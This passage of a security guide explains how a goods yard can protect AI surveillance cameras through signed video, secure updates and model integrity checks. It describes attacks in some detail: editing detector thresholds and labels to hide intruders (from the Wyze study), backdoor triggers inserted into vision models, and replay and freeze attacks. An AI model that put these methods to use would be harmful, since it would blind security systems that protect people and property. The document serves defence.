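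Write $H$ for the hash function, $I$ for the encoded complete picture and $F_i$ for each later frame. The camera calculates

$$h_0=H(I),\qquad h_i=H\big(h_0,\,H(F_i)\big),\qquad g=H(h_0,h_1,\dots,h_n).$$

Every later hash includes $h_0$, which ties each frame to the complete picture it depends on. The camera then writes a short record containing $g$, the start and end times, a running counter, the first hash of the previous group and usually the list of individual hashes. It signs the record and inserts it into the video in a packet that ordinary players ignore.

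To check a group, a program recalculates $g$ from the video it received. If one bit of one frame has changed, $g$ no longer matches, and the list of hashes shows which frame is responsible. The list also shows whether frames are missing. If they are, ONVIF allows the result "authentic" with a note about the missing pieces. This is sensible on an unreliable network, but an interceptor could get the same result by deleting the frames showing a thief, so the yard should check the camera when frames are missing at night.

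An interceptor can also remove all the signatures, which ONVIF acknowledges is easy. This leaves an ordinary unsigned video, which a checking program reports as "not signed". The recorder has to raise an alarm if a camera that normally signs its video stops doing so.

The signatures also don't cover some header data, because recorders legitimately store and move it in different ways. ONVIF admits that some of this data can affect how the video looks. A recorder could reduce the risk by storing each camera's usual headers and reporting any change.

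ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a guide for buyers and manufacturers, says media signing proves that video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor. The specification supports only the narrower claim that nobody has changed the video since the camera transmitted it. The camera signs video after encoding it, so a change made before encoding would go undetected.

Cameras that sign their video are already on sale, but the shared standard is still new. Axis customers have to switch signing on, according to Axis' *Signed Video*. ONVIF first published its specification, which covers live video in H.264 and H.265 but not sound, in December 2024. It expects to finish the add-on, which sets the requirements for products, at the end of 2026. A yard buying cameras before then should confirm that its recorder and cloud service can check the camera maker's signatures.

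### What the signatures cost

At 2 Mbit/s and 15 frames a second, an average frame takes up 16,667 bytes. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, but a large quantum computer could forge it, if one is ever built. ML-DSA-44 is a *post-quantum* method, meaning it is designed to resist such a computer, but each signature takes up 2,420 bytes.

| Signature | Extra data, one per frame | Extra data, one per second | Extra storage for 200 cameras, per day |
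|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.4% | 0.03% | 17 GB per frame; 1 GB per second |
| ML-DSA-44, 2,420 bytes | 14.5% | 1% | 627 GB per frame; 42 GB per second |

(The last column gives the total for signing every frame, then for signing once per second.)

ONVIF's list of hashes adds another 480 bytes a second, or 0.2% of the video, at 32 bytes per frame and assuming that the encoder doesn't split frames into several pieces. That is more than a 64-byte signature each second but much less than a post-quantum signature. A camera can omit the list to save space, but a failed check then shows only that something in the group is wrong or missing.

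Post-quantum signatures add little to a live alarm today, because a forger would have to break the key before the recorder checked the frame. They are more useful for recordings that a court may examine in ten years, by which time someone could have broken the old key and used it to forge old footage.

Signing less often uses less data but delays verification. The recorder can't verify the first frame of a one-second group until the signature arrives after the last frame, and the camera's secure chip also needs time to produce the signature. ONVIF recommends splitting groups that last more than five seconds.

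A one-second delay in detecting tampering hardly matters to a guard who needs a minute to reach the fence, but it could be too long in a car. RoboTack hid a pedestrian by altering a median of 14 frames, so with one signature per second, much of the attack could be over before the car's computer detected it.

The end of a clip may also lack a signature, because the signature for a group comes later in the video. This could leave about the last second of the yard's ten-second clip unprotected if groups last one second, or the whole clip if they last ten. The recorder can avoid this by extending the upload slightly to include the next signature.

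### Old footage with a valid signature

A signature alone doesn't stop an intruder from replaying old video, because Tuesday's footage of an empty yard will still have valid signatures on Friday.

ONVIF's counter and its link to the previous group help reveal old groups inserted into a live stream, because the counter jumps and the first old group contains the wrong hash for the group before it. But a new stream has no previous group, so its first record contains zeros instead of a hash. An interceptor could cut the connection and replay an old stream from the start.

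The recorder should therefore compare the signed time with its own clock as the video arrives. If it rejects anything more than five seconds old, an interceptor can delay the video by up to five seconds but can't replace tonight's video with last night's. A program that checks the recording a month later can't use the same test, though it can compare the signed time with the recorder's log.

These checks depend on accurate clocks. An intruder with the camera's password could set its clock to tomorrow night and obtain signed footage of an empty yard in advance. Staff should limit who can change the clock, and cameras should get the time from a server whose identity they check. For stronger protection, the recorder can send the camera a new random number every few minutes for the camera to include in the data it signs, since footage made earlier can't contain the right number.

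Cryptography can't stop an interceptor from blocking messages, but it can help the receiver notice. Signed detection messages need timestamps as well as sequence numbers, because a gap in the numbers reveals a dropped message only when a later one arrives. An interceptor who blocks every message leaves no gap, so the camera should also send a signed message every few seconds when it has detected nothing. The receiver can then treat silence as a warning.

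### Resizing and re-encoding

ONVIF's signatures cover the encoded video, so they remain valid when the recorder copies or exports a clip, as long as it keeps the encoded data unchanged and includes the signing information. If the recorder recompresses the clip to save bandwidth, the hashes no longer match, even if the video looks the same.

The cloud model has a related problem because it needs small, decoded frames. The recorder should upload the original encoded clip, and the machine that runs the model should check the signatures before decoding and resizing it. If a different machine does the check, someone could alter the frames between that machine and the model.

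When pictures must be re-encoded, the machine that does it can check the original signatures and then sign the new version with its own key. Anyone who relies on the new signature has to trust that machine. If the original is kept for a few weeks, investigators can at least compare the two versions.

A hash that ignores small changes can still match compressed copies of a picture, but it might also accept an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change too.

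### The short link from sensor to processor

A picture travels from the sensor to the processor before a camera can sign its encoded video. The MIPI Alliance, which writes standards for connections inside electronic devices, has a set of specifications for protecting this link. One defines how the sensor and processor prove their identities and set up a secure session. Another, Camera Service Extensions 2.0, provides integrity protection for the picture data and lets designers add encryption.

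The same specification includes a frame counter that reveals lost or repeated frames, and a timer that reveals when data stops arriving, according to the MIPI Alliance. It also includes a simple checksum to detect transmission errors. An interceptor could alter a frame and calculate a new checksum to match, but couldn't do the same with integrity protection, because that requires a secret key the interceptor doesn't have.

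Commands to the sensor also need protection, because an intruder can blind a camera by changing its exposure. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a December 2025 specification that adds integrity protection and optional encryption to the channel carrying these commands.

Hardware to protect the picture link is already on sale. Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs, advertises a module that detects replayed and altered data and handles up to 26 or 60 Gbit/s, depending on the type of connection. Those are the company's own figures, but the lower one is about 35 times the 746 Mbit/s that one yard camera produces as uncompressed video.

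The module can check integrity, encrypt, or switch between the two. AES-CTR, one of its encryption methods, lets an interceptor flip chosen bits in a picture without reading it. A designer who has to choose should therefore keep the integrity check on, even if the pictures travel unencrypted.

These checks normally use one secret key that the sensor and processor share, which makes them fast enough to run on every frame. But either end could have produced a given check value, so the value can't prove to a court where a picture came from. The camera still has to sign the encoded video.

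MIPI designed its specifications mainly for cars, where a cable may run several metres between sensor and computer. Aledhari and colleagues say that carmakers' special requirements limit their use of encryption and authentication methods from other industries, which helps explain why a separate standard is useful. The MIPI Alliance says that industrial and internet-connected cameras can use the specifications too. In the yard's cameras, the link between sensor and computer is inside a closed housing, so staff should secure the network first.

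### Signatures on medical scans and photographs

DICOM, the standard for medical scans, also allows a scanner to store a digital signature in the file. If the scanner signed each scan before sending it, and the radiologist's software checked the signature, an interceptor could no longer alter the scan unnoticed. Without that check, signing the scans would have made no difference in the hospital test.

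The signer can choose which parts of a DICOM file to cover. A signature over the image alone stays valid after a clerk corrects a misspelled name, but an intruder could then attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient. Covering the patient's identity as well prevents this, but every correction to it then requires a new signature. Mirsky and colleagues observed in 2019 that healthcare security policies mostly dealt with privacy and access rather than integrity. This may be one reason signatures aren't used more widely, since encryption satisfies a privacy policy without any signature on the scan.

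For news photographs, several camera makers follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera attaches a signed record of how it made the picture, and editing software can add its own signed entries. As TV Tech's *The AI Dilemma* explains, a checker can confirm that the record belongs to the file and that the file still matches it. The check doesn't prove that every statement in the record is true, or that the picture wasn't altered before the first signature.

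C2PA cameras are of limited use to a goods yard so far. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video. Sony also says its system can verify that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat picture on a screen, which a signature alone can't do. Galaxus' *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos* reports that the service can't check pictures already posted on social networks. One likely reason is that the networks recompress pictures and remove attached data.

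In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations a C2PA system for two camera models (Canon, 2026). The system adds timestamps from outside authorities, which show that a signature existed by a certain time and so make it difficult to backdate a forgery. They don't show when the camera took the picture, and Canon warns that the capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong.

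The two approaches may eventually converge. ONVIF became a liaison member of C2PA in June 2025, according to Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025).

### How a Nikon camera signed a false picture

In August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a signed and an unsigned photo into one picture and sign the result (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography.

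Nikon suspended the service and then revoked the certificates it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why neither step fully solved the problem. Suspending the service stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available checking tools also didn't look up revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced that lookup, his false pictures failed the check.

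Revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of origin. A checker couldn't easily separate genuine pictures from forgeries, because both had valid signatures from the same kind of camera.

Repairing the service has taken Nikon far longer than suspending it did. In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) described the service as still disabled. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in the camera's October firmware and doesn't include a fix for signing. Nikon could have fixed the flaw without listing it, so this is weak evidence about the flaw, but the list gives no sign that the service has returned.

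The yard can prepare for a similar failure before buying signed video. Staff should ask how the maker would revoke one camera's certificate, and check that the recorder and the cloud service would both reject it afterwards. ONVIF's method gives each camera its own key, so a thief who copied one could forge video from only that camera, but someone who stole the key the maker uses to issue certificates could create false identities for any number of cameras.

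A copied key can also damage trust in old recordings. ONVIF advises checking an expired certificate against the video's stated recording date, because otherwise every recording would become invalid after a few years. But a thief with an expired key could put an old date on new footage. If the yard stores hashes of each day's video with an outside timestamping service, investigators can distinguish recordings that existed before the theft from forgeries made later.

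Camera makers can prevent most copying of the signing key by storing it in a secure chip that never releases it. An attacker who controls the camera's software can still get fake pictures signed, because the chip signs whatever hash the software sends.

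## Judging what malicious camera firmware could do to the camera's AI

Someone who controls a camera's firmware can alter the picture before the camera analyses or signs it, which an interceptor in the fence cabinet can't do. Hostile firmware can also be harder to remove than a device in a cabinet. A restart clears changes to the camera's working memory but not to its permanent storage, and some stored changes survive even an official update. Restarting a suspect camera may therefore erase evidence without removing the hostile firmware.

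### Pictures, model, settings and alerts

The gate camera's software passes each frame to the on-camera model, checks the resulting boxes, labels and scores against its settings, and sends the recorder a detection message if they qualify. Malicious firmware can interfere at any of these steps.

| What the intruder changes | How it could hide a thief | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, before the model receives it | The model gets a stored frame of the empty gate | A person in the recording but no detection; if the recording is false too, a mismatch with a neighbouring camera |
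| Model file, or the weights in memory | The model ignores anyone who carries a certain object | A different file hash, unless only the copy in memory changed; perhaps more mistakes in ordinary scenes |
| Settings | A higher threshold, a person relabelled as a package, or a watched area that leaves out the gate | A different settings file; misses that follow a pattern, such as everyone in one corner of the picture |
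| Alerts | The software deletes the detection message | More detections in the camera's own log than messages at the recorder |

The same changes can cause false alarms. For example, if the firmware sends a fake detection message, the recorder uploads a clip with nobody in it.

Malicious firmware can give the camera's AI model an old frame while it sends the real video to the recorder, so an intruder can make the model's output wrong without falsifying the recording.

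Since hostile firmware can falsify the camera's reports, staff need another way to check them. They can run a trusted copy of the model, with the correct settings, on the recorder's video. This could reveal a changed model, setting or alert, but it would miss a thief if the firmware had also erased them from the recording. To detect that, the yard needs a second camera with a view of the gate.

A camera can output false images even if its firmware is intact. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes how hardware connected between the sensor and the processor can supply fake video, which the camera's software then accepts as genuine.

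### An identical model with a different threshold

Write $s$ for the score the model gives an object, $t$ for the threshold and $A$ for the part of the picture the camera watches. The gate camera reports a person only if

$$s>t,\qquad \text{label}=\text{person},\qquad \text{box inside }A.$$

Suppose a man climbs the gate and the model gives him a score $s$ of 0.62. The camera reports him if the threshold is 0.5, but not if an attacker has raised it to 0.7. The model file is unchanged in both cases, so its hash still matches the maker's value. Because the hash covers only the calculation of $s$, staff also need to check the threshold, the list of labels, the watched area and the program that applies them.

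A quick walk test could also miss the change, because a guard standing under the gate lamp might score 0.93 and set off the alert at either threshold. The test should include someone who is hard to detect, such as a person crouching at the far end of the fence at night.

The higher threshold might show up in the scores of past alerts. If 30% of genuine alerts at the gate used to score between 0.5 and 0.7, the chance that 20 independent alerts would all fall outside that range is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. A run like that would justify inspecting the camera. But the yard can make this comparison only if the camera sends scores with its alerts.

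### HiddenLayer's study of Wyze cameras

The closest published demonstration comes from the AI security company HiddenLayer. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examines Wyze's inexpensive home cameras, which detect people with an on-camera model. The researchers gained full control of the cameras through a flaw in the setup procedure. Wyze had patched the flaw in one camera model in January 2024, but it reappeared in a newer one and had to be patched again.

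The detector could recognise people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces. It alerted the camera's owner to a person only when the score was above 0.5. The researchers edited the two settings files that held the thresholds and labels. This let them suppress detections and make the camera label a person as a package, without having to change the neural network. In two of their test pictures, the people scored 0.81 and 0.82, so raising the threshold to 0.7 wouldn't have hidden them, but raising it to 0.9 would have.

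The camera's main program and its detection program exchanged pictures and results inside the camera. Tracey and colleagues put a relay between the two programs and read their messages, which is a man-in-the-middle attack within one device. They used the relay to study the detector, but an intruder in that position could probably drop or change its results. The messages contained labels and box positions but no scores, so a recorder that received only those messages couldn't have checked for missing scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

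It was also easy to check the wrong model. The camera downloaded its person detector separately from its main firmware, and the model was embedded in a larger program file. One camera also stored six other model files that it didn't appear to use, since it worked as before when the researchers deleted them. If the yard's cameras were built this way, staff could verify the main firmware and all six files without checking the model that detects people. They should ask the supplier which file the running model comes from and how it reaches the camera.

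In the study, the researchers worked on their own cameras and didn't distribute false firmware through an update. The detector's files were in a folder for temporary data, which many devices clear at restart. The researchers don't report whether their edits survived a restart, so an intruder might have to make them again each time.

News coverage made the result sound broader than it was. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024) says the hack turned crooks into dogs, but that result came from a picture of a dog that someone held in front of a person, which required no change to the firmware. The person's score was 0.45 with the dog in view and 0.81 after the researchers masked out the dog.

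SC Media also reports that the researchers considered their work too impractical to threaten camera owners. In their own account, they say this about the pictures held up to the camera, whose effect varied with distance and angle. Editing the camera's settings avoids this problem. It requires control of the camera, which is difficult for a stranger to get but could be much easier for the contractor who installs it.

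### Lenovo webcams that accepted unsigned firmware

The Wyze researchers altered a camera's AI without delivering false firmware. Eclypsium's *BadCam Now Weaponizing Linux Webcams* instead shows how an intruder could replace the firmware on two Lenovo webcams, but does not show what this would do to AI. The webcams installed new firmware over USB without checking for a valid signature, so someone who had taken over the attached computer could replace the firmware without touching the camera.

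The webcam still worked normally, but it could also pose as a keyboard and type commands into the computer. If the owner wiped the computer and reinstalled everything, the camera could infect it again. Eclypsium thus demonstrated a danger to the computer. Malicious firmware could presumably alter the picture too, since the camera's software also handles it, but Eclypsium didn't test this or connect the camera to an AI model.

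When a computer runs a detector on a webcam's pictures, firmware that makes the webcam act as a keyboard may be more dangerous than firmware that alters the pictures. With enough access, the commands it types could replace the detector's model or change its threshold while leaving the pictures genuine.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025), a public record of the flaw, gives a severity of 6.8 out of 10 and describes an attacker with physical access. That may understate the risk, because Eclypsium's method also works from a computer the attacker controls remotely. As of August 2025, the record listed no known exploitation.

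Lenovo fixed the flaw in firmware version 4.8.0, according to SecurityWeek's *BadCam*. Eclypsium describes the remedy as an updated installation tool. The difference matters to a buyer because an intruder doesn't have to use the official tool, so the camera itself has to reject unsigned firmware.

### Unsigned apps on an Axis camera

The yard's cameras install only firmware signed by their maker, but that rule may not cover apps added to the camera. Many network cameras can run apps from other companies, for instance to count vehicles or read number plates.

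Tenable's *AXIS Camera App Malicious Package Distribution Weakness* describes a test on one such camera, the Axis M3044-V. Someone with a login could install an unsigned app, and the app's installation script ran with full control of the camera. The researchers made an app that survived restarts and firmware updates, though not a factory reset, and named it to look like an official security module. An owner who updated the firmware and glanced at the list of apps might therefore conclude that the camera was clean.

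Tenable reported the problem to Axis in August 2017. Axis agreed that apps should have signatures but replied that "there is no easy solution to the problem without breaking compatibility". Its later changes came in stages:

| Version of Axis's camera software | Treatment of apps |
|---|---|
| 9.20 | Checks a signature if there is one; still accepts unsigned apps |
| 11.2 | Lets the owner refuse unsigned apps |
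| 12.0 | Refuses unsigned apps by default |
| 13.0 | Requires a signature on every app, except in a special mode for developers |

Axis Communications' *ACAP application signing* covers the history up to version 12.0, and its *ACAP developer mode* describes version 13.0. A newer version doesn't resolve the risk from unsigned apps on cameras already in use. Axis Communications' *Accept or deny unsigned ACAP applications* warns that, in the version that lets the owner choose whether to accept unsigned apps, those already installed stay on the camera after the owner starts refusing new ones. Staff who tighten this setting should also review every app already on the camera.

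Accepting unsigned apps remains risky. Axis Communications' *Security Advisory CVE-2026-0541* (2026) describes a flaw in version 12 that lets an app gain more control than it should have. To exploit it, an attacker must deceive the victim, and the camera must accept unsigned apps.

Tenable's researchers didn't test an AI model. Their app replaced the camera's motion detector, which suggests that a hostile app could replace other analysis software too. But they replaced the detector to gain control and didn't try to hide anyone from the camera.

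### Flaws that gave full control of Axis cameras

Tenable's method required a login, but an intruder on the network could take full control of an Axis camera without a password by combining three flaws that the security company VDOO announced in June 2018. VDOO's *Significant Vulnerabilities in Axis IP Cameras* (2018) lists seven flaws in total, affecting 390 models.

Trend Micro's *Patch Now* lists what an intruder could do with that control, including freezing the video, switching motion detection on or off, and altering the software. Frozen video could deceive both a guard and a model, while disabling motion detection could stop alerts without changing the picture. This is good evidence that an intruder could reach the functions that matter, but simple motion detection doesn't necessarily use a neural network. Trend Micro also reported that nobody had exploited the flaws in real attacks,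 and Axis had already released fixes.

The server that manages the cameras can be a more valuable target than any one of them. In 2025, researchers at the security company Claroty disclosed flaws in Axis software, including a program for configuring fleets of cameras. The flaws could let an attacker run code on the management server without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Uncover Critical Flaws in Axis CCTV Software* reports that an internet scan found more than 6,500 exposed servers, with no known exploitation. The researchers said each server could manage hundreds or thousands of cameras. If the yard configured its cameras through such a server, an intruder there might be able to change settings on all 200 without altering any camera's firmware.

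### Hidden triggers in finished models

A *backdoor* in a camera's AI model can make it miss one intruder while still passing every ordinary test. The model works normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a symbol on a bag, and then gives the output the attacker wants. A gate camera would detect guards each time they tested it, but could miss a thief carrying the bag.

Many backdoors require tampering with the model's training. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, instead added one to finished models. Their attack inserts a small network that looks for the trigger, followed by a calculation that chooses between two answers:

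$$y=m\,a+(1-m)\,b.$$

Here $b$ is the model's ordinary answer and $a$ is the attacker's. The added network sets $m$ to 1 if it detects the trigger and to 0 otherwise, so without a trigger the model returns $b$. The attacker doesn't need the training data and doesn't have to retrain the original model.

In tests on five image models, the added part took less than 2 milliseconds and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%. The reported success rate was 93.5%, but the network found 89.3% of the regularly shaped triggers that were present. The second figure is more useful for judging whether a thief's single attempt at the gate would work. The researchers also found that they could easily replace the models in 54 of 116 Android apps. They use a smart camera as an example of a target, but the apps ran on phones.

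The extra branch is a visible change to the model's structure. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by replacing a narrow strand of the existing network with one trained to recognise the trigger. The replacement outputs roughly 0 for ordinary pictures and a large number, such as 20, when the trigger appears. The attacker connects this output directly to the score for the answer they want. If the gate model's raw scores are 8 for "person" and 3 for "nobody", the trigger raises "nobody" to 23 and the model reports an empty gate. The attacker needs to know the network's layout but not the values of its weights.

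The attack typically worked more than 99% of the time on every type of network tested, but its effect on ordinary accuracy varied much more. On a standard collection of photographs, the median loss was 1.3 percentage points for VGG-16, a large network, and 13.6 for MobileNet-V2, a compact one. Cameras usually have room only for compact models, so staff who regularly run the same test clips would have a fair chance of noticing the drop in accuracy.

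Checking the model file's hash would be less likely to reveal the tampering. In one version of the attack, Qi and colleagues left the stored file untouched and replaced part of the model as the computer loaded it into memory, so the file's hash would still have been correct.

#### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that retrains models taken from phone apps, also without changing their structure. On average, it succeeded 12.5% more often than DeepPayload. A program computes a different, nearly invisible trigger for each picture. The paper gives the example of a smart camera that mistakes a rifle for a phone when a trigger appears in the scene. This doesn't fit the method well, because a person can't easily carry a pattern computed for a picture the camera hasn't taken yet. The attacker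 would probably have to alter the picture inside the camera, and someone who can do that has simpler options.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, changed the model only in memory. They used Rowhammer, a technique that accesses parts of a memory chip so often that nearby bits flip. After mapping which bits would flip on a particular chip, they arranged the model's weights so that the flips created a backdoor. The trigger worked close to 90% of the time on three memory chips, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 83%. All the tests used a standard set of small pictures. The attacker only needs to run a program as an ordinary user on the same machine as the model, so the method is more relevant to a shared gateway or cloud server than to a camera, where malicious firmware can write to the memory directly.

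A backdoor can also be partly outside the model. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the backdoor between the model and a specialised chip from a dishonest manufacturer. The model misbehaves only on that chip, so the yard's staff couldn't find the backdoor by checking the model file. However, few thieves could arrange such an attack.

None of these experiments altered the model in a working surveillance camera, but there is some evidence from a real phone product. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model that Android's SafetyCore service uses to detect sensitive images and manipulated it to bypass detection. A similar attack could work on cameras. The HiddenLayer researchers hadn't seen the format of Wyze's model before, but they worked out enough of it to read the network's layers.

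An intruder who controls the whole firmware rarely needs a backdoor in the model, because dropping detection messages is simpler. A backdoor is more useful to someone who can replace the model but not the rest of the software, such as an employee of the model's supplier.

### Whether anyone has done this

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of malicious firmware altering the answers of a camera's AI. Hijacked cameras are better known as tools for spying and as members of *botnets*, groups of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* describes a fictional scenario in which a city's traffic cameras issue thousands of false tickets after someone tampers with their model. The tampering takes place in an online software store rather than in a camera.

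The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring, because few owners would think to examine a camera's firmware after it missed a thief. Cases may also be lacking because intruders rarely need to do anything subtler than freeze the picture.

For the yard, the rating depends mostly on how easily someone can get into the camera. In the earlier ranking, one camera's firmware had a feasibility of 0.1 and a risk of 0.3, assuming the camera checked signatures. If the cameras accept unsigned apps and share one password, a feasibility of 0.4 is more realistic. The risk then rises to 1.3, or to 3.2 for thieves who need only the gate camera. At 3.2, the camera's firmware would rank above the recorder (2.7) but still below the cable in the fence cabinet (4.5).

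## Securing firmware and model updates

A good update procedure keeps the risk from camera firmware low, but it has to cover the whole update path, because an intruder needs only one unprotected step.

### From source code to a running camera

The maker's programmers write source code, and a build machine turns it into the file that cameras run. An intruder on that machine can add code to the file that reviewing the source won't reveal. The maker can detect such additions with a *reproducible build*, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. The maker runs the build on two separately managed machines and compares the hashes of the resulting files. If they differ, one machine may have added something. Many builds produce different files for harmless reasons, such as embedding the time of day, so makers have to remove those differences first. A match doesn't rule out harmful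 code in the source itself, since both machines would include it.

The maker then signs the file's hash together with the version number and the camera model. If the signature didn't cover the model, an intruder could install genuine firmware for an indoor camera on the gate camera, which might then stop working. Like a camera's signing key, the maker's private key belongs in a secure chip. A person should approve each signature so that an intruder on the build machine can't get their own firmware signed.

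An attacker who intercepts update traffic but can't forge an update can still withhold one. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker answers the camera's update checks with an old signed response, so the camera keeps a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed. An expiry date on each response counters this. If each response is valid for only a day, a camera that hasn't received a new one by the next day can alert its operator.

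The camera itself must check the signature before installing anything, which the Lenovo webcams didn't do. In 2025, intruders exploited a similar weakness after breaking into the company that hosted the website of Notepad++, a free text editor. They redirected some users' update requests to their own server, and older versions of the updater didn't check downloads strictly enough to reject the fake updates. The intruders didn't need access to the developer's source code or build machine.

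A camera with room for two copies of its firmware can install the new version beside the old one. If the power fails during the update, the camera still has a working copy.

*Secure boot* repeats the signature check every time the camera starts. The first program, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, checks the signature on the second before running it, the second checks the third, and so on. This catches firmware that an intruder wrote directly to the camera's storage, bypassing the updater. Secure boot covers only the files that the maker included in the sequence, and apps, settings and models are often left out.

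These checks all accept an old version because its signature is still valid. If version 12 has a flaw that version 13 fixes, an intruder could reinstall version 12 and exploit the flaw. *Rollback protection* prevents this with a stored minimum version number that can only increase. Once that number is 13, the camera rejects version 12.

The yard can't go back to an older version either, even if version 13 misses people in the rain. The camera should therefore raise the number only after the new version has passed a trial, although this leaves the trial cameras open to a rollback during the trial. If a fault appears later, the maker can release the old detector with the security fix as version 14.

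*Attestation*, a signed report by a device of which software it is running, lets the recorder check the result. As the camera starts, each program hashes the next one and adds the hash to a record in a secure chip. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th program and $H$ the hash function, the record is

$$r_0=0,\qquad r_i=H\big(r_{i-1},\,H(s_i)\big).$$

Software can add to this record but can't rewrite it until the next restart, so a malicious third program can't remove the entry that the second program made for it. To prevent replay, the recorder sends the camera a new random number, as it can for signed video. The chip signs that number together with the final value of the record, and the recorder compares the value with the one the maker published.

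This record is far better evidence than the version number on a camera's settings page, which malicious firmware can fake. But it shows only what the camera loaded at startup, so it doesn't change if someone later alters the model's weights in memory, as Roy and colleagues did with Rowhammer.

### Models, thresholds and label lists

Makers often ship the on-camera model separately from the firmware, as Wyze did, so each of these protections must also cover the model. The camera should check the model's signature before loading it, refuse older models with known faults, and include the loaded model's hash in the attestation report.

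Staged release matters for models as well as firmware. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its software, crashing about 8.5 million of them. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the program, but not data files of this type. A yard that tests firmware on a few cameras but lets new models reach all 200 overnight runs the same risk.

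Signing each file separately isn't enough, because genuine files can be incompatible. A detector typically returns a number for each object, and a label list maps that number to a name. Suppose the old model used 0 for "person" and 1 for "vehicle", and the new one swaps them. If an intruder installs the new model but keeps the old list, both files have valid signatures, yet the camera labels every person as a vehicle and sends no alert. A new model may also give lower scores than the old one, so the old threshold filters out people the model detects correctly.

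The maker should therefore sign one list, a *manifest*, that names the exact firmware, model, label list and default threshold that belong together. The camera should refuse any other combination.

Yard staff choose each camera's threshold and watched area, so the maker can't supply those settings. It can instead sign a permitted range, say 0.3 to 0.6 for the threshold, and the camera can reject a value such as 0.99, which would suppress most alerts. For values within the range, the yard can require two people to approve a change before it signs the new settings file with its own key. If the attestation report includes that file's hash, the recorder can compare it with the hash of the approved version. One staff member's stolen login would then no longer be enough to suppress a camera's alerts.

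### Dividing the power to sign

If a single key approves every update, a thief who copies it can release firmware for every camera the maker has sold. The Update Framework, a published design for software updates, limits the damage by assigning different keys to different roles and requiring several signatures for important roles. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the root role, one of four required roles, lists the trusted keys for each role and the minimum number that must sign.

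| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for all roles | Replace the other keys and take over the whole system |
| Targets | The names and hashes of approved files | Approve a false file, but not present it as current |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the approval lists are current | Very little |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hide new updates for a while |

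The timestamp role prevents freeze attacks by stopping an adversary from replaying out-of-date signed files, according to *tough 0.23.0*, the docs.rs documentation for a library that implements the framework. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be on a connected server. The root keys can stay in a safe because the maker rarely needs them. A thief who wants cameras to install false firmware needs all three of the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, or enough root keys to replace them.

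The benefit of requiring several signatures is easy to calculate. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, so $p=0.01$. With one key, the chance of a forged update is 1%. If any two of three keys must sign, a thief needs at least two:

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=0.000297+0.000001\approx 0.03\%.$$

That is about 34 times safer. Requiring all three keys would protect even better against theft, but losing any one of them would then stop the maker from releasing fixes. If each key also has a 1% yearly chance of being lost, the maker would be unable to release fixes in about 3% of years, compared with 0.03% under the two-of-three rule.

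These figures apply only if the keys are stored independently. If all three are in one office, and there is a 0.2% chance that a burglar steals them all, the risk of forgery rises from 0.03% to about 0.23%. The keys should be kept in different places, by different people, with different passwords.

Key thefts can also go unnoticed, so a buyer should ask how often the maker replaces its keys as well as how many it has. If the maker replaces all three keys every year, the chance of a forgery over ten years is about 0.3%. If it never replaces them, each key has a 9.6% chance of being stolen over the decade, and the chance that a thief gets the two needed for a forgery is about 2.6%.

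#### Uptane, the version for vehicles

A car contains many small computers (electronic control units) from different suppliers, and each vehicle may need its own combination of software. A server has to select and sign that combination on request, so the signing key must be kept on a connected machine, where an intruder is most likely to find it. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems could tailor updates to each vehicle or withstand a break-in, but not both.

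Uptane, a standard based on The Update Framework, uses two repositories. The Image repository holds signed information about all available software, and its keys stay offline. The Director repository decides which vehicle gets which software and uses online keys. A unit that performs *full verification* checks both repositories and installs only software on which they agree. An intruder with the Director's keys can choose among genuine files but can't add a false one.

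The same split would suit the yard. A management server could schedule version 13 for camera 17, but the camera would accept only a version 13 file signed with the maker's offline keys. An attacker who broke into the server through flaws like those Claroty found could then make a camera install the wrong version of the maker's firmware, but not firmware of their own.

Some units are too weak to run all these checks, so they perform *partial verification*, checking a single signature from the Director. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* warns that such a unit has no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key. The standard allows partial verification for secondary units, which receive their updates through a more capable one. Units that check nothing can't receive updates over the air. A yard with a few old cameras that can't check signatures could follow the same rule and update them only by hand.

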